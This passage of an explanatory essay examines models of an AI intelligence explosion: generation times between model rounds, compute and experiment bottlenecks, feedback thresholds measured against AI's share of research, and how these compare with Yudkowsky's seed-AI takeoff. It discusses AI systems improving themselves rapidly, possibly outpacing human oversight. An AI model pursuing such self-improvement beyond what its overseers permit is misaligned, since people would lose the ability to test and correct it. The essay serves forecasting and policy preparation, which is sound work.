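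A λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Ord notes that λ is at or below 1 in the standard model because researchers get in each other's way. If both numbers were really half as large, *r* would be unchanged, but *p* would fall to about 1.2, and progress would take about 32 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. So even with a perfect estimate of *r*, we would know only whether fully automated research accelerates, not how quickly.

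### How long does each round take?

In the growth equation, improvement happens at every instant. In practice, developers design a new system, train it, test it, and only then use it to help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time* and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement to whether growth could run away to infinity.

If every round of improvement takes three months, only four rounds fit into a year. Each improvement is finite, however large, so capability is still finite at the end of the year. Making each round shorter than the last isn't necessarily enough to change this. If the rounds take twelve months, then six, then four, then three (twelve divided by the round number), their total length still grows without limit as rounds are added, so only a finite number fit into any fixed period.

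But if each round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Capability would then become infinite even if every round added only the same small amount. Runaway growth therefore requires the time per round to approach zero fast enough.

Ord thinks this is very unlikely, since some steps will always take time. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes unless somebody also improved the model itself. Chan and colleagues point out that large training runs can take three months or more.

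Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose capability rises by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. After a year it has multiplied by about 310 and the growth rate is still climbing, but capability never becomes infinite. In the models economists had been using, any growth faster than exponential reached infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks that once the length of the rounds is taken into account, growth that is faster than exponential but always finite is the normal case.

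He suggests that an intelligence explosion might have several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. It accelerates as AI takes over the research and the rounds get shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles into a new, much faster exponential, and eventually it levels off. The middle of this sequence, with its transition between two steady rates, looks a lot like the growth modes Hanson found in economic history.

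None of this makes the process safe. Ord points out that research only ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year, even if it never accelerated further.

A minimum time between model generations could bring jumps back. If progress becomes ten times as fast but each new model still takes three months, every model arrives with what used to be two and a half years of progress. The underlying research would be smooth, but the people who test and release the models would see large jumps from one model to the next, with no system in between to study unless developers tested partly trained versions along the way.

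### What could hold the loop back?

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that might prevent an explosion. One is diminishing returns, which *r* is supposed to measure. Another is the need for computing power and data. AI may also be unable to do some tasks, and some processes, such as training, take time however clever the researchers are.

Computing power is probably the most serious of these for an explosion driven by software alone. AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and most of the computing in AI research already goes into tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models.

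Suppose an idea has to work at 1% of the size of a leading model before anyone can trust it, and a company's chips can run a hundred such tests a month. If a million AI researchers replace a thousand people, they might choose better tests, but the company can still run only a hundred a month. More efficient software lets each test achieve more, but it also makes the leading model more powerful by the same factor, so a test at 1% of that model's size still takes the same number of chips.

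Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu's limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments to much larger models, and better AI might let them do this for more kinds of ideas.

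Cunningham and colleagues describe how tasks that AI can't do might turn an explosion into a short "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it makes that process a thousand times as efficient, the total computing needed falls only by about half. The improvement looks like rapid acceleration at first, but it stops once the other process uses nearly all the remaining computing.

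AI research could also accelerate while the rest of the economy does not. An AI can quickly check whether a change to a program makes it run faster, and learn from the result. Finding out whether a medicine works or a business plan succeeds takes much longer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which affect the economy. A narrow acceleration would be hard to detect with Christiano's test, which is based on growth in world output.

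### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI already contributes enough to its own progress to keep it accelerating even if developers stopped adding people and chips. They calculated that this would require each one-point gain in the best model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase, based on how much AI engineers say the technology speeds up their work, was about 9%.

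At the threshold, each doubling of software efficiency raises research productivity just enough to keep the next doubling on schedule. In the model, a doubling adds about four and a half points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, the doubling makes research roughly twice as productive, which is just enough. If each point raises it by 9%, research becomes only about one and a half times as productive, so the effect of each improvement fades unless people add more resources.

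This is the most direct evidence that a software explosion had not begun by September 2026, but a different estimate of software progress could reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so *r* is 1. They also list an estimate that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which AI has already passed. Another estimate, that efficiency has been growing 2.5 times a year for leading models, would raise the threshold to about 18%.

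The 9% figure is also uncertain, because people are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up. But Cunningham and colleagues think the number has been rising. In a survey by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, technical workers said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a figure of roughly four times for one of its 2026 models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research work done by AI with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". It used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside check would be valuable.

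The speedup from AI can differ from the share of the work it leads. In Davidson's model, if AI took over 26% of research tasks, people could move to the rest, making research at least 1.35 times as fast, and up to about 2.5 times as fast if AI did its tasks in abundance.

The same rule shows how a steady rise in automation could produce a late burst of speed:

| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum speed-up |
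|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Going from 80% to 90% automation adds slightly more speed than the first 80% did. The rule assumes that people can move freely between tasks and that nothing else, such as a chip shortage, slows the work. But if it is roughly right, Christiano and Yudkowsky could both have been partly right about AI research. AI would help noticeably for years, as Christiano expected, and most of the acceleration would still come near the end.

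It might be hard to tell when the feedback becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the strength of the feedback against the growing difficulty of research, and finds that the feedback can cross that threshold before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold when research is very productive. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will run away, since the relationship between capability and progress may change later.

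In the same model, improvements that spread between companies can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even if no single company's research is. Suppose each of three equal companies gets 60% of the feedback it needs from its own improvements and another 30% from each of its two rivals. The total is 120%, so all three accelerate, although any one would slow down if it were cut off. Shared progress, as Hanson pictured it in the old argument about locality, is then compatible with an intelligence explosion and may even be what makes one possible.

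### How much of the 2001 picture is left?

These models bring back much of what Yudkowsky described in *Creating Friendly AI*. AI does the research that improves AI, mainly by changing software, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. Once people are no longer needed, the pace can quickly exceed anything they could manage. Chan and colleagues take seriously the possibility that years of progress could be compressed into months or less, and they want governments to prepare because there may be no time to do so once the acceleration starts.

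Even the idea that a takeoff could start in a system without general intelligence has partly returned. Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI that would be good at redesigning itself before it was good at much else. The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe would also begin with AI that excels at improving algorithms but is still unreliable at many other kinds of work.

However, Yudkowsky's scenario starts with a small team whose program nobody would find alarming, while the recent models start with an industry that already spends enormous sums on AI, employs thousands of researchers and uses AI for much of its programming. The recent models also rely on a long series of improvements to many parts of the process, rather than on one program that comes to understand its own source code.

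The timescale has changed too. Seventeen months to reach a tenfold speed-up is much longer than "weeks or hours to superintelligence", though later stages would go much faster than earlier ones. These models don't rule out a final stretch of weeks, but for it to last only hours, AI would have to make large improvements without long experiments or training runs.

That could happen if an AI found a way to keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one each time. Developers already make some improvements this way, and Chan and colleagues mention it as a possible way around long training runs, but nobody knows how much it can improve a model. If it could produce large improvements, the generation time might fall from months to days, and the takeoff would look much more like the one Yudkowsky expected.
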